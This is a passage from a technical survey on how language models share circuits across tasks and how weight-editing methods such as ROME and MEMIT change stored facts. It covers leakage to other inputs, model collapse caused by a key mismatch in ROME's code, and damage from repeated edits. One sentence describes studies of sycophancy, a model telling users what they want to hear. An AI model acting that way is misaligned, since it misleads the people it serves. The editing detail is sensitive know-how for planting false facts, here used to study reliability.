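The backbone made up at least half of each circuit, but most pairs of circuits had little in common. The median Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.11, and it fell only to 0.10 after Hanna and colleagues removed the backbone. This seems to conflict with the average of 0.56 that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG. One difference is that Hanna and colleagues compared connections, which are far more numerous than components. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but connect it to different heads. This isn't the full explanation, because Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap for most pairs of tasks when they compared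 whole components. The two studies also used different tasks and different rules for choosing a circuit's size, which may account for the rest.

Being in every circuit is also a fairly weak requirement, because an MLP block counts as part of a circuit if even one of its connections is in it, however little that connection contributes. The finding shows that many tasks use MLP blocks at every depth, but not that they depend equally on every block.

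In Li and Subramani's results, the location of a circuit depends on its size. When they kept the top-scoring 10% of components, the circuits lay mostly in later layers. When they kept only the top 1%, the circuits shifted towards earlier layers in every model, and most of the highest-scoring components were in early to middle layers. Addition in the two Gemma models was an exception, with its top components mostly in the last few layers. Overall, the top-1% results give some support to the early-layer claim.

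But scores based on pairs of prompts can exaggerate the importance of early components, and they miss components that do the same thing on both prompts. Circuit membership is therefore unreliable evidence about early layers, whether a component is included or left out. When whole layers were deleted, which avoids this problem, the first layer was far more important than the middle ones.

Lan and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small suggest that, among the early layers, importance is concentrated in layer 0 rather than spread evenly. The MLP block in layer 0 was critical for all three kinds of series, but ablating the layer 1 block lowered performance by only 9% on numerals, 35% on number words and 8% on months. The blocks in layers 8 and 10 mattered more than the layer 1 block on every task, and the layer 9 block mattered about as much as the layer 0 block.

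Deng and colleagues' findings are another reason not to equate "early" with "general". Eight of their ten groups of country features started in the first layer, as did all the groups for words and verbs, while the groups for relations were concentrated in later layers. A late feature for "capital city" therefore applies to far more countries than an early feature for China.

### Three explanations for the overlap

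Two tasks might share a component because they use the same algorithm, because every task needs what the component does, or because the component contains separate parts that happen to serve different tasks. Different explanations can apply to different components in the same model, but they lead to different predictions.

**A shared algorithm.** If tasks share components because they pose similar problems, similar tasks should overlap more than dissimilar ones, and each shared component should do the same job in each task. The repair of GPT-2 Medium is the best evidence for this. Hanna and colleagues also found an overlap of 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, and an average overlap of 0.27 among IOI, Colored Objects and a task about which object is in which box. Both are well above the median of 0.11. According to Li and Subramani, *Circuit Compositions*,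 by Mondorf, Wold and Plank, found that similar string operations have overlapping circuits, which can be combined to perform more complex operations.

Some attention heads fit this explanation well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits for a copying task across inputs from different frequency bands. Induction heads help the model continue a sequence it has seen before, and in Pythia-1b all of them belong to the core that the circuits share. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that restoring two heads, 9.1 and 10.7, improved number comparison far more than restoring random pairs did, with no clear effect on ten other tasks. Lan and colleagues found that head 9.1 in GPT-2 small also helps produce the next member of a series. A head can therefore be useful for several related tasks without being general-purpose.

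Addition and science questions depend on many of the same components, which a shared algorithm can't easily explain. Li and Subramani raise this objection to earlier studies, which treated overlap as evidence of a common algorithm without checking whether the shared components were also necessary for unrelated tasks.

If the shared components provide something that all processing needs, removing them should harm unrelated tasks and ordinary text, and they shouldn't be able to perform any task by themselves. This fits the damage from ablating Li and Subramani's shared cores, the attention sink in layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B, the incoherent text that Deng and colleagues saw after ablating frequently active features, and the IOI circuit's failure to continue a series. Similarly, when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task, it usually recovered little of the model's performance,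 even though both circuits contained every MLP block.

This explanation allows for general-purpose components at any depth. Layer 0 may extend the embedding, while later MLP blocks store facts or adjust representations for the layers that follow. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a similar mixture in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One form of sycophancy has no dedicated heads and relies on a shared hub of heads and on general-purpose heads in early layers. However, Li and Subramani didn't analyze what the 14 shared MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B do, so the main evidence that these blocks perform a common function is the range of tasks that use them.

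Tasks may seem to share a component because the component is too coarse a unit. If it contains separate parts for different tasks, overlap should shrink when researchers examine smaller parts, and ablating those parts should harm mainly the intended task. Li and Subramani found this when they moved from components to neurons. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but share almost no important neurons. The Jaccard index for neurons was close to zero for most pairs of tasks. The main exception was the two sets of science questions.

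Neuron circuits may be more specific than component circuits partly because removing them removes less of the model. The neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain about 1% of its MLP neurons on average, while the component circuits contain most of its MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons they kept for each prompt from 10% to 30%, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. Even so, neuron circuits remained more specific than component circuits.

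A single attention head can also contribute to unrelated computations, even when the model represents the information for each one separately. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences, each produced by several independent processes. The models kept information about each process in its own set of directions in the residual stream, but a single head could help update several of these sets.

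An attention head may be too small a unit of analysis as well as too large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into simpler parts and finds that most of those that control attention have weights in every head of their layer. This is only weak evidence that the heads work together, since a part can have some weight in a head without doing anything important there.

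The most important distinction for editing is between a shared utility and a unit that is too coarse. If an MLP block contains separate parts for different tasks, an edit that changes its response to only a few inputs could leave the other tasks unaffected. If the tasks all need the same output from that block, changing that output will affect all of them, however few weights the edit touches. Ablating the whole block does the same damage in both cases.

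## How an edit to one fact reaches other inputs

ROME edits a fact by changing one weight matrix, which the model applies at every token. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris therefore also changes, at least slightly, what that layer adds to the residual stream when the model processes a recipe. A short formula gives the exact size of the change in that layer.

### How causal tracing picks a layer

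Causal tracing compares three runs of the model. In the first, the model runs normally and the experimenter stores every activation. In the second, the experimenter adds noise to the subject's embeddings. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one activation stored in the first. The rise in the probability of the right answer from the second run to the third measures how much that activation contributes.

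Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the output of a single MLP block had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. This raised the probability by up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs at the subject's last token and 1.6 points for attention outputs. ROME edits layer 17, roughly the centre of the range where the MLP outputs mattered most.

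The tracing results thus point to a range of layers rather than a single one. The subject's last token also isn't always the decisive one. For "Windows Media Player", the model relied on the word "Windows", but ROME would still make its edit at the last token.

### The key, the value and the change that joins them

The key $k^*$ is the vector that enters the down-projection at the subject's last token, which is "le" for the Space Needle. In GPT-2 XL, it consists of 6,400 neuron activations. These depend partly on the preceding text, so ROME places each of 20 short random texts before the subject in turn and averages the resulting keys.

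The value $v^*$ is the vector that the MLP block should output at "le". ROME uses at most 20 steps of gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when substituted for the block's output at that token. No weights change during this search.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key contains no information about what comes after the subject. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key, and the edit affects both. To limit this, the search for $v^*$ also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". This doesn't always work. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

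The last step is to change the down-projection $W$ so that it turns $k^*$ into $v^*$. Let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, describe the aim as preserving the outputs for these keys while storing the new pair:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - W K \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k^* = v^*$$

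Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, an unknown vector that enforces the condition, gives $(\hat W - W)KK^\top = \Lambda k^{*\top}$. Writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ and rearranging,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The second equation follows from the first and the condition $\hat W k^* = v^*$.

The matrix $C$ is the covariance of ordinary keys (without subtracting the mean). It measures how strongly each neuron is active in ordinary text and which neurons are active together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys for all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles, not just names. Its scale doesn't matter, because any constant factor cancels out.

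The change is called rank-one because it is a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector. Despite this simple form, it can alter all of the roughly 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL's layer 17 down-projection.

### The share of the edit that another key receives

For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes from $Wk$ to $\hat Wk$. Substituting the formula for $\hat W$ gives the difference:

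$$\hat Wk - Wk = (v^* - Wk^*)\;\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The first factor is a vector that is the same for every input. The fraction is a single number, the share of the edit that $k$ receives. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit leaves alone. Within this layer, an edit therefore adds a weaker or stronger copy of the push from Seattle to Paris to other inputs, reversed if the share is negative, rather than random noise. If the denominator is close to zero, the change becomes very large. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the direct cause of some models' collapse after a single edit.

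As an invented example, suppose that keys have only two coordinates and that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary text uses the first coordinate much more than the second. Here $C^{-1}k^* = (0.1,\ 1)$, and the denominator is $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$. The key $(1, 0)$, which lies entirely along the common direction, receives $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$ of the edit. If ROME ignored $C$ and treated all directions alike, that key would receive $1/2$.

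| Key | Share of the edit with $C$ | Share if $C$ is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0), common direction | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| (3, 0), common direction, typical size | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| (0, 1), rare direction | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1) | −0.82 | 0.00 |

Using $C$ protects heavily used directions by moving the edit onto rarely used ones. Keys on the rare direction receive almost the full edit, and the last key, which would have been unaffected without $C$, receives a large change in the opposite direction. $C$ also protects the common direction only partly. If the entries of $C$ are average squares, a typical key on that direction has a length of about 3, not 1, and receives 0.27 of the edit. Some later methods restrict the change to directions that ordinary keys hardly use.

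Another weakness is that $C$ measures how often and how strongly a direction is active in text, not how much the model depends on it. The first token's signal is essential to many attention heads, but only one key in each text comes from the first token. Unless the activations there are very large, directions that matter only at that position have little weight in $C$.

### Which inputs have similar keys

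Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same fraction and measured it for 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. They point out that it measures the overlap between two keys after a transformation by $C^{-1/2}$, which evens out how much ordinary text uses each direction. If the model stored every subject on its own direction, all the fractions would be zero. Most were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not. Larger models generally had less overlap. When a developer makes several edits in a row, the unwanted changes add up.

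In layer 0 of GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-2, an edit to a fact about the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky would carry over to the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky with a share of more than 0.95. In GPT-J, the share was 1.00, so changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would change Bukovsky's too. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs overlap because they are closely related, and both men were native Russian speakers. But "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from different companies, also had a share of 1.00 in GPT-J.

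The way models process tokens offers a simpler explanation. In GPT-J, as in Pythia, attention and the MLP block run in parallel, so the MLP block in layer 0 reads only the current token. Any two names that end in the same token must have the same key there. Both Vladimirs end in "ovsky", and both operating systems end in "1". An edit in layer 0 would therefore apply to the final token rather than the whole name, and it would affect every text that contains that token.

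Hu and colleagues also report that overlap is weaker in earlier layers. They infer this from kurtosis, which is high when most values cluster around zero and a few lie far away. But a few pairs with nearly complete overlap, like the two Vladimirs, also raise kurtosis, so this doesn't show that early layers are safer to edit.

### From one layer to the final answer

The formula describes only what the edited matrix adds at one token. The layers above then process the altered stream, and attention can carry the change to later tokens. Those layers may cancel or amplify a small change, so a developer can't tell from the share whether the answer will change.

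One case suggests that the push at the edited subject is unusually strong. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into vocabulary scores after each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, the first sign of South Africa appeared in layer 39, and "South" became the top prediction in layer 42. After a ROME edit in layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top prediction in layer 24. The new fact therefore doesn't seem to pass through the model the way the old one did.

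He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that the push can also displace other answers. They made edits in GPT-J such as "The tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower", then asked which country the tallest building in the world is in. The right answer is now France, but an edited model may give the intermediate answer, "Eiffel Tower". After edits in layer 5, the intermediate answer displaced the right one in 29.8% of the questions the model could otherwise answer, compared with 3.2% before editing. In 46% of cases, the old answer was still among the model's ten most likely tokens, which fits the view that ROME outweighs a fact without erasing it.

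An edit can also miss inputs it should reach. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In the second sentence, the model has to retrieve the fact before "Space Needle" appears, so the edited key is not present to trigger the new value.

### How MEMIT spreads the change over several layers

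MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can store thousands of facts at once. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find the vector $z$ that the stream should contain at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then works upwards from layer 3. At each layer $\ell$, the MLP block has to supply an equal part of the difference that remains:

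$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{z - h^{(L)}}{L - \ell + 1}$$

Here $L$ is 8 and $h^{(L)}$ is the current stream after that layer. Layer 3 supplies one sixth of the difference, layer 4 one fifth of what is left, and layer 8 all of the rest. Changing one layer also changes the keys in the layers above, so MEMIT reruns the model after each step and collects new keys for the edited facts.

If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the parts to add, the change to each down-projection is

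$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects existing outputs more and stores the new facts less exactly.

For a single fact, the change that another key $k$ receives simplifies to

$$\Delta k = r\;\frac{(C_0^{-1}k^*)^\top k}{1 + (C_0^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The extra 1 keeps the denominator away from zero. But it shrinks the edited key's share of the change by the same factor as every other key's, so within one layer MEMIT is no more selective than ROME. Spreading the change across six layers makes the change in each layer smaller, but it reduces the unwanted effect on another input only if that input's keys resemble the edited ones in some layers and not in others. A name whose keys resemble the edited name's in all six layers could still receive most of the combined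 change.

### Which layers the methods edit

Layer numbers in the table start from 0, and the default layers come from *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024).

| Model | Total layers | Early layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 0–9 | 17 | 13–17 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 0–5 | 5 | 3–8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 0–5 | 5 | 4–8 |

The defaults in Llama-2-7B, like those in GPT-J, are at the edge of the early layers, just above the layers that join word fragments.

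Yoon and colleagues found a better site in an even earlier layer. They made 1,000 separate edits in each layer of Llama-3-8B, restoring the model after each one, and layer 1 gave the best combined score. With ROME, every edit there made the new answer more likely than the old one, 98% of edits carried over to paraphrases, and the model correctly answered 85.7% of questions about neighbouring facts. Some of the errors on neighbouring facts would occur without an edit, because unedited models also make mistakes. In a separate test with settings so cautious that only a third of edits worked, the model answered 87.6% of these questions correctly, so a single edit probably lowers accuracy on neighbouring facts by about two percentage points.

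Layer 1 was also the best layer to edit in Llama-2-7B, where earlier researchers had chosen layer 5. The down-projection in layer 1 contains the model's super weight and helps to produce the first token's massive activation, and the same MLP block joins word fragments. An edit there therefore changes one of the matrices the model most depends on. Single edits in layer 1 of Llama-3-8B did not make its text noticeably more repetitive, but Yoon and colleagues didn't measure how well the edited models predicted ordinary text.

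Their test of neighbouring facts could also miss the kind of leakage that is most likely in an early layer. It uses CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. In one example, the edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The neighbouring questions are about other organizations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the airline AnadoluJet, and none of these organizations has a name ending in "University". If an edit in layer 1 moved many other universities to Glasgow, these questions wouldn't reveal it.

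### Why earlier layers often work better

An edit should carry over to a rephrased question, so the rephrased question has to produce a similar key. He et al. compared the keys for original and rephrased prompts in GPT-J for 500 facts. The average cosine similarity between the keys fell steadily from about 0.80 in layer 5 to about 0.50 in layer 25. Since the key can't depend on words after the subject, the difference must come from the words before the subject, which affect its vector more in later layers as attention mixes in more context.

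Edits in deeper layers also carried over less well. The table's column for rephrased questions comes from 240 edits, and the other two columns come from a separate set of 100 edits.

| Edited layer in GPT-J | New answer beats the old one | Rephrased question answered correctly | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 89.6% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
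| 20 | 94.0% | 31.7% | 65.6% |

No deeper layer did better than layer 5 in any column. An edit at layer 20 still nearly always worked on the original prompt, but it worked for little beyond that wording. The tests by He and colleagues didn't include layers before 5, where keys for different names that end alike should become harder to tell apart. The best layer is probably one where the model has identified the subject but hasn't yet mixed in much of the surrounding text. That would help explain why the best layer varies by model, since GPT-2 models take more layers than Llama models to join word fragments. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that edits carried over best around layer 17.

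### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely predicts where an edit will succeed. Many of the facts they traced in GPT-J seemed to lie outside the layers that MEMIT edits, for example in layers 0 to 2 or 15 to 19. Yet ROME's edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

Scores were this high almost everywhere, so tracing had little variation left to predict. This weakens the finding that the choice of layer explains nearly all the differences in success, since the last layer alone may account for much of the variation. But the researchers got similar results when they measured paraphrases and neighbouring facts instead.

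Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer when noise hides the subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what other layers contribute, wherever the fact was originally stored. Their experiments used short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, so the pattern may differ for other kinds of knowledge or in larger models.

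The result of a trace also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL, they got layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle's location, rephrasing the prompt changed the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are a few hand-picked cases, and the layers all fall in the same broad region. The results fit Meng and colleagues' observation that the effect builds up over several MLP blocks, but they give little reason to prefer layer 17 to its neighbours.

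The exact layer often has only a modest effect on whether an edit succeeds. Datta and colleagues compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. In Llama-2-7B, the accuracy of edits on one set of questions was 0.967 with a fixed layer and 0.969 with a layer chosen for each fact. The gap was larger for biographical facts in Gemma3-12B, at 0.85 against 0.93. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, found that choosing a layer for each fact clearly beat a fixed layer in Llama-3-8B. However, their fixed layer was the one their ROME baseline used, which may not have been the best available, and their method changes the matrix in a different way. Datta and colleagues ranked layers by how often the edit produced the requested answer, so their best layer isn't necessarily the one where an edit disturbs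 other inputs least.

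## When a targeted change breaks the whole model

A single edit can leave a model unable to write a sensible sentence. Yang and colleagues' worst ROME edit to GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity from about 69 to about 26,000. Most ROME edits barely change perplexity, and in 2024 two groups independently traced the sudden failures to an inconsistency in ROME's published code. Models can also fail after many edits that each looked harmless, and these failures seem to have several causes.

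### Two versions of one key

ROME's formula uses a single key for the subject, averaged over prompts with random text in front. Call this average $\bar k$. The published code used $\bar k$ in some places but the key from the bare prompt, $k^u$, in others. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, give the change that the code actually made to the down-projection $W$:

$$\Delta = (v^* - Wk^u)\;\frac{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k^u}$$

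If the same key appears twice in the denominator, the denominator is a weighted sum of squares, so it is always positive. With two different keys, positive and negative terms can cancel and leave the denominator close to zero.

The invented example from the previous section shows the effect. Let $C$ have 10 and 1 on its diagonal, let $\bar k = (1, 1)$, and suppose that the bare prompt gives $k^u = (1, -0.09)$. Then $C^{-1}\bar k = (0.1,\ 1)$, and the two possible denominators are

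$$0.1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-0.09) = 0.01$$

If the push towards the new answer stays the same size, the update is now 110 times as large.

| Key | Share of the edit, intended formula | Share of the edit, published code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the averaged key | 1.00 | 110 |
| (1, −0.09), the bare prompt's key | 0.009 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0), common direction | 0.09 | 10 |
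| (3, 0), common direction, typical size | 0.27 | 30 |

Given the subject on its own, the edited layer still produces exactly the value that ROME chose. But the edit can change the layer's output for ordinary tokens, including those later in the same prompt, many times more than it changes the output for the subject.

Yang and colleagues measured the denominator for edits that broke a model and for 1,000 other edits. The perplexities in the table are the highest in each group.

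| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity before editing | Collapse cases, published code | Collapse cases, $\bar k$ used throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.77 | 26,085 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.04 | 25,909 | 51.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.18 | 10,575 | 33.20 |

The numerator can't explain the failures. In the collapse cases it was about twice its normal size in GPT-2 XL, less than twice in GPT-J, and smaller than normal in Llama-2-7B.

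Gupta and colleagues also tried the opposite repair, using the bare prompt's key everywhere. This also prevented sudden collapse in GPT-J. That is good evidence that the damage came from mixing the keys and not from either key alone.

### Why the first token exposes the error

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that caused collapse had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. In the bare prompt, the key therefore comes from the first token, whose vector is nearly the same in every text and unlike the vectors at later positions. When random text precedes the prompt, the subject is no longer the first token and has an ordinary key.

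Benz and colleagues reproduced this in GPT-2 XL with three new edits. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, multiplied perplexity by 50. An edit to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt did no such damage. Neither did an edit to "Sri Lanka", which opens its prompt but has more than one token, so its key comes from its last token rather than the first position.

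The first token's unusual state develops before the edited layer. In GPT-2 XL, first-token keys were about as spread out as other keys until layer 8, then rapidly became alike. By layer 17, where ROME makes its edit, their average distance from their common centre was 0.58, compared with 13.9 for keys at later positions.

Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B normally avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special marker before the text, so the subject is never first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also broke these three models. First-token keys in these three models didn't become alike in the same way, so collapse doesn't require that similarity.

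The researchers also tested whether the position signal alone makes the first token special. In GPT-2 XL, giving the first token the second token's position lowered the average perplexity after edits that cause collapse from 19,878 to 1,398, which still leaves the model useless. The same change didn't prevent collapse in GPT-J or Llama-2-7B. This is expected because these models use position only inside attention, where the first token can attend only to itself, whatever its position number. In the encoder of T5-3B, where tokens can also attend to later ones, the first token's vectors looked like those of other tokens.

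The coding inconsistency caused the collapse, and the first token's special state exposed it. The failures therefore don't show that facts about first-token subjects are dangerous to edit, or that the model is especially fragile at the edited layer. An update hundreds of times too large would probably do great damage in many other layers too.

### What the repair costs

Using the averaged key throughout keeps the model stable, but most edits to these subjects then fail. Only 5.19% of the former collapse cases produced the new answer in GPT-2 XL, compared with 30.59% in GPT-J and 18.65% in Llama-2-7B. The success rate normally exceeds 90%. The edits fail because the repaired formula stores the fact under $\bar k$, and the bare prompt's key receives little of the edit, only 0.009 of it in the invented example.

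Yang and colleagues therefore also put random text in front of the prompt when using the edited model, so that the subject is no longer first.

| Model | Edits that work, repair only | Edits that work, repair and added text | Rephrased prompts answered correctly, repair and added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.19% | 100% | 16.88% |
| GPT-J | 30.59% | 100% | 32.94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.65% | 91.27% | 29.37% |

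Success on rephrased prompts stayed below the 42–50% that the same method reached on other facts. The remedy also requires users to add text whenever a question opens with an edited subject.

For most facts, the repair does little harm to the edit. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate edits in GPT-J with both versions of the code. The share of edits in which the new answer scored higher than the old one fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%, while the same measure for paraphrases rose from 96.3% to 99.1%. On neighbouring facts, the share in which the correct answer scored higher rose from 75.8% to 80.6%.

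EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods, includes the repaired version as R-ROME. Benz and colleagues confirmed that R-ROME makes the China edit harmless, but the library's ordinary ROME still broke the model. Results published under the name ROME may therefore include damage that the intended formula wouldn't cause.

### Subjects that end in a period

The collapse cases in Llama-2-7B differ in that their subjects all end in a period. Only 21 of the 21,919 facts in CounterFact are such cases, and the same edits did no serious damage in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. Yang and colleagues found the same mismatch between the averaged key and the bare prompt's key, but they couldn't explain why a final period would produce it.

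Sun and colleagues reported in 2026 that periods can develop massive activations, as first tokens do, which suggests a possible reason. In Llama-2-7B this happens in layer 1, before the usual ROME site in layer 5. The key for one of these subjects comes from the period. If the period acted like a first token in the bare prompt but less so after random text, the two keys would differ sharply and the denominator could shrink.

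Neither study tested this inference. One problem is that Sun and colleagues describe periods as attending to themselves whatever came before, which would make the two keys similar. For the explanation to hold, the random text would have to weaken this effect, perhaps because it contains periods of its own. The explanation would also have to account for why Llama-3-8B tolerates the same edits.

### Training only the most important weights

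ROME's sudden failures came from an enormous update, but a model can also break when training changes a few weights by much smaller amounts. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) trained only small sets of weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on four-choice science questions, where guessing gets about 25% right. For comparison, they used LoRA, which adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a weight matrix and so adjusts all its entries together.

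| Weights trained | Number trained | OLMo-1B accuracy | OLMo-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Positions labelled as super weights | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Positions labelled as super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| 4,096 such positions and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
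| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% | not tested |

Training the labelled positions reduced the loss on the training questions but hugely increased perplexity on held-out data. The comparison with random positions shows that training a sparse set of weights doesn't necessarily break the model.

In OLMo-7B, training these positions reduced accuracy more than deleting the known super weights did. Zeroing two super weights left accuracy at 60.5%, although perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. A model can apparently still rank four given answers after losing the ability to predict ordinary text.

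The label "super weight" is imprecise here because OLMo-1B has only two known super weights, so a set of 100 or 4,096 must consist mainly of other weights. The paper is also inconsistent about how the positions were chosen. Its methods section describes ranking weights by size, but according to its discussion of limitations, the training experiments used Yu and colleagues' positions. Size is a poor guide to importance. In five other models, zeroing two down-projection weights chosen for their size had no measurable effect.

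It is therefore unclear whether the true super weights or the many other large weights caused the collapse. Training the same set with the two known super weights frozen would help settle this. The random control also needs repeating because it was run only once, on OLMo-1B.

Subramanian and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a large weight leads to a large activation, a large gradient and a large update. But they also argue that their type of optimizer limits updates at such positions, which fits poorly with a runaway loop. A simpler possibility is that some of these weights multiply very large activations. Training changed the weights by an average of 8% in OLMo-1B, and a change of that size could greatly alter the output of an MLP block.

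### Why damage builds up over many edits

Each edit leaves a small change in the layer's response to other inputs, and the next edit starts from the altered matrix. If edit $t$ adds the push $p_t$ and a key $k$ receives the share $s_t(k)$, the total change after $T$ edits in one layer is

$$W_T k - W_0 k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, s_t(k)$$

The combined size of many changes grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits if the changes point in unrelated directions, because they partly cancel, and in proportion to that number if they all point the same way. A hundred equally large changes would add up to about 10 times one change in the first case and 100 times in the second.

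*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) treats proportional growth as the worst case and gives two more reasons for damage. First, some directions carry only very weak signals in the original model, so a change that is small in absolute terms can overwhelm them. ROME adds to this risk because it steers edits towards rarely used directions. Second, the main directions of the model's representations drift as edits accumulate, especially the weakly used ones, so a calculation based on the original model becomes less accurate.

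This drift is a particular problem for methods that edit several layers, such as MEMIT, whose covariance matrices normally come from the unedited model.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) concludes that repeated edits mainly disturb directions linked to general abilities, not just those that hold facts. This would explain why protecting known facts isn't enough to prevent collapse. AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that hardly affect a protected set of knowledge, survived more edits than the other methods compared but eventually collapsed too.

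Gupta and colleagues' repair of ROME shows that gradual damage and sudden collapse are separate problems. They applied 5,000 edits to GPT-J without restoring the model in between. At the end, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 62.4% of cases with the original code and 97.9% with the repaired code. But the repaired version preferred the right answer on only 59.5% of neighbouring facts, where chance is 50%, down from 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model. The repair thus preserves the edits much better than the facts around them, and performance on other language tasks still declines gradually.

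### Why studies of repeated editing disagree

Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found that within 25 successive ROME edits, both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J retained none of the edited facts and no longer preserved unrelated answers. MEMIT kept perfect scores on both measures in GPT-J, but Singh doesn't say how many MEMIT edits were made.

In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* by Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), MEMIT failed completely. The researchers edited CodeLlama-7B, CodeQwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to use invented changes to Python functions, such as a new name for "tuple" or a different order of arguments. They then gave each model five attempts at programming problems and ran the programs. The table shows the share of problems each model solved among those that didn't involve a changed function.

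| Method | After a single edit (CodeLlama / CodeQwen / DeepSeek) | After successive edits (same order) |
|---|---|---|
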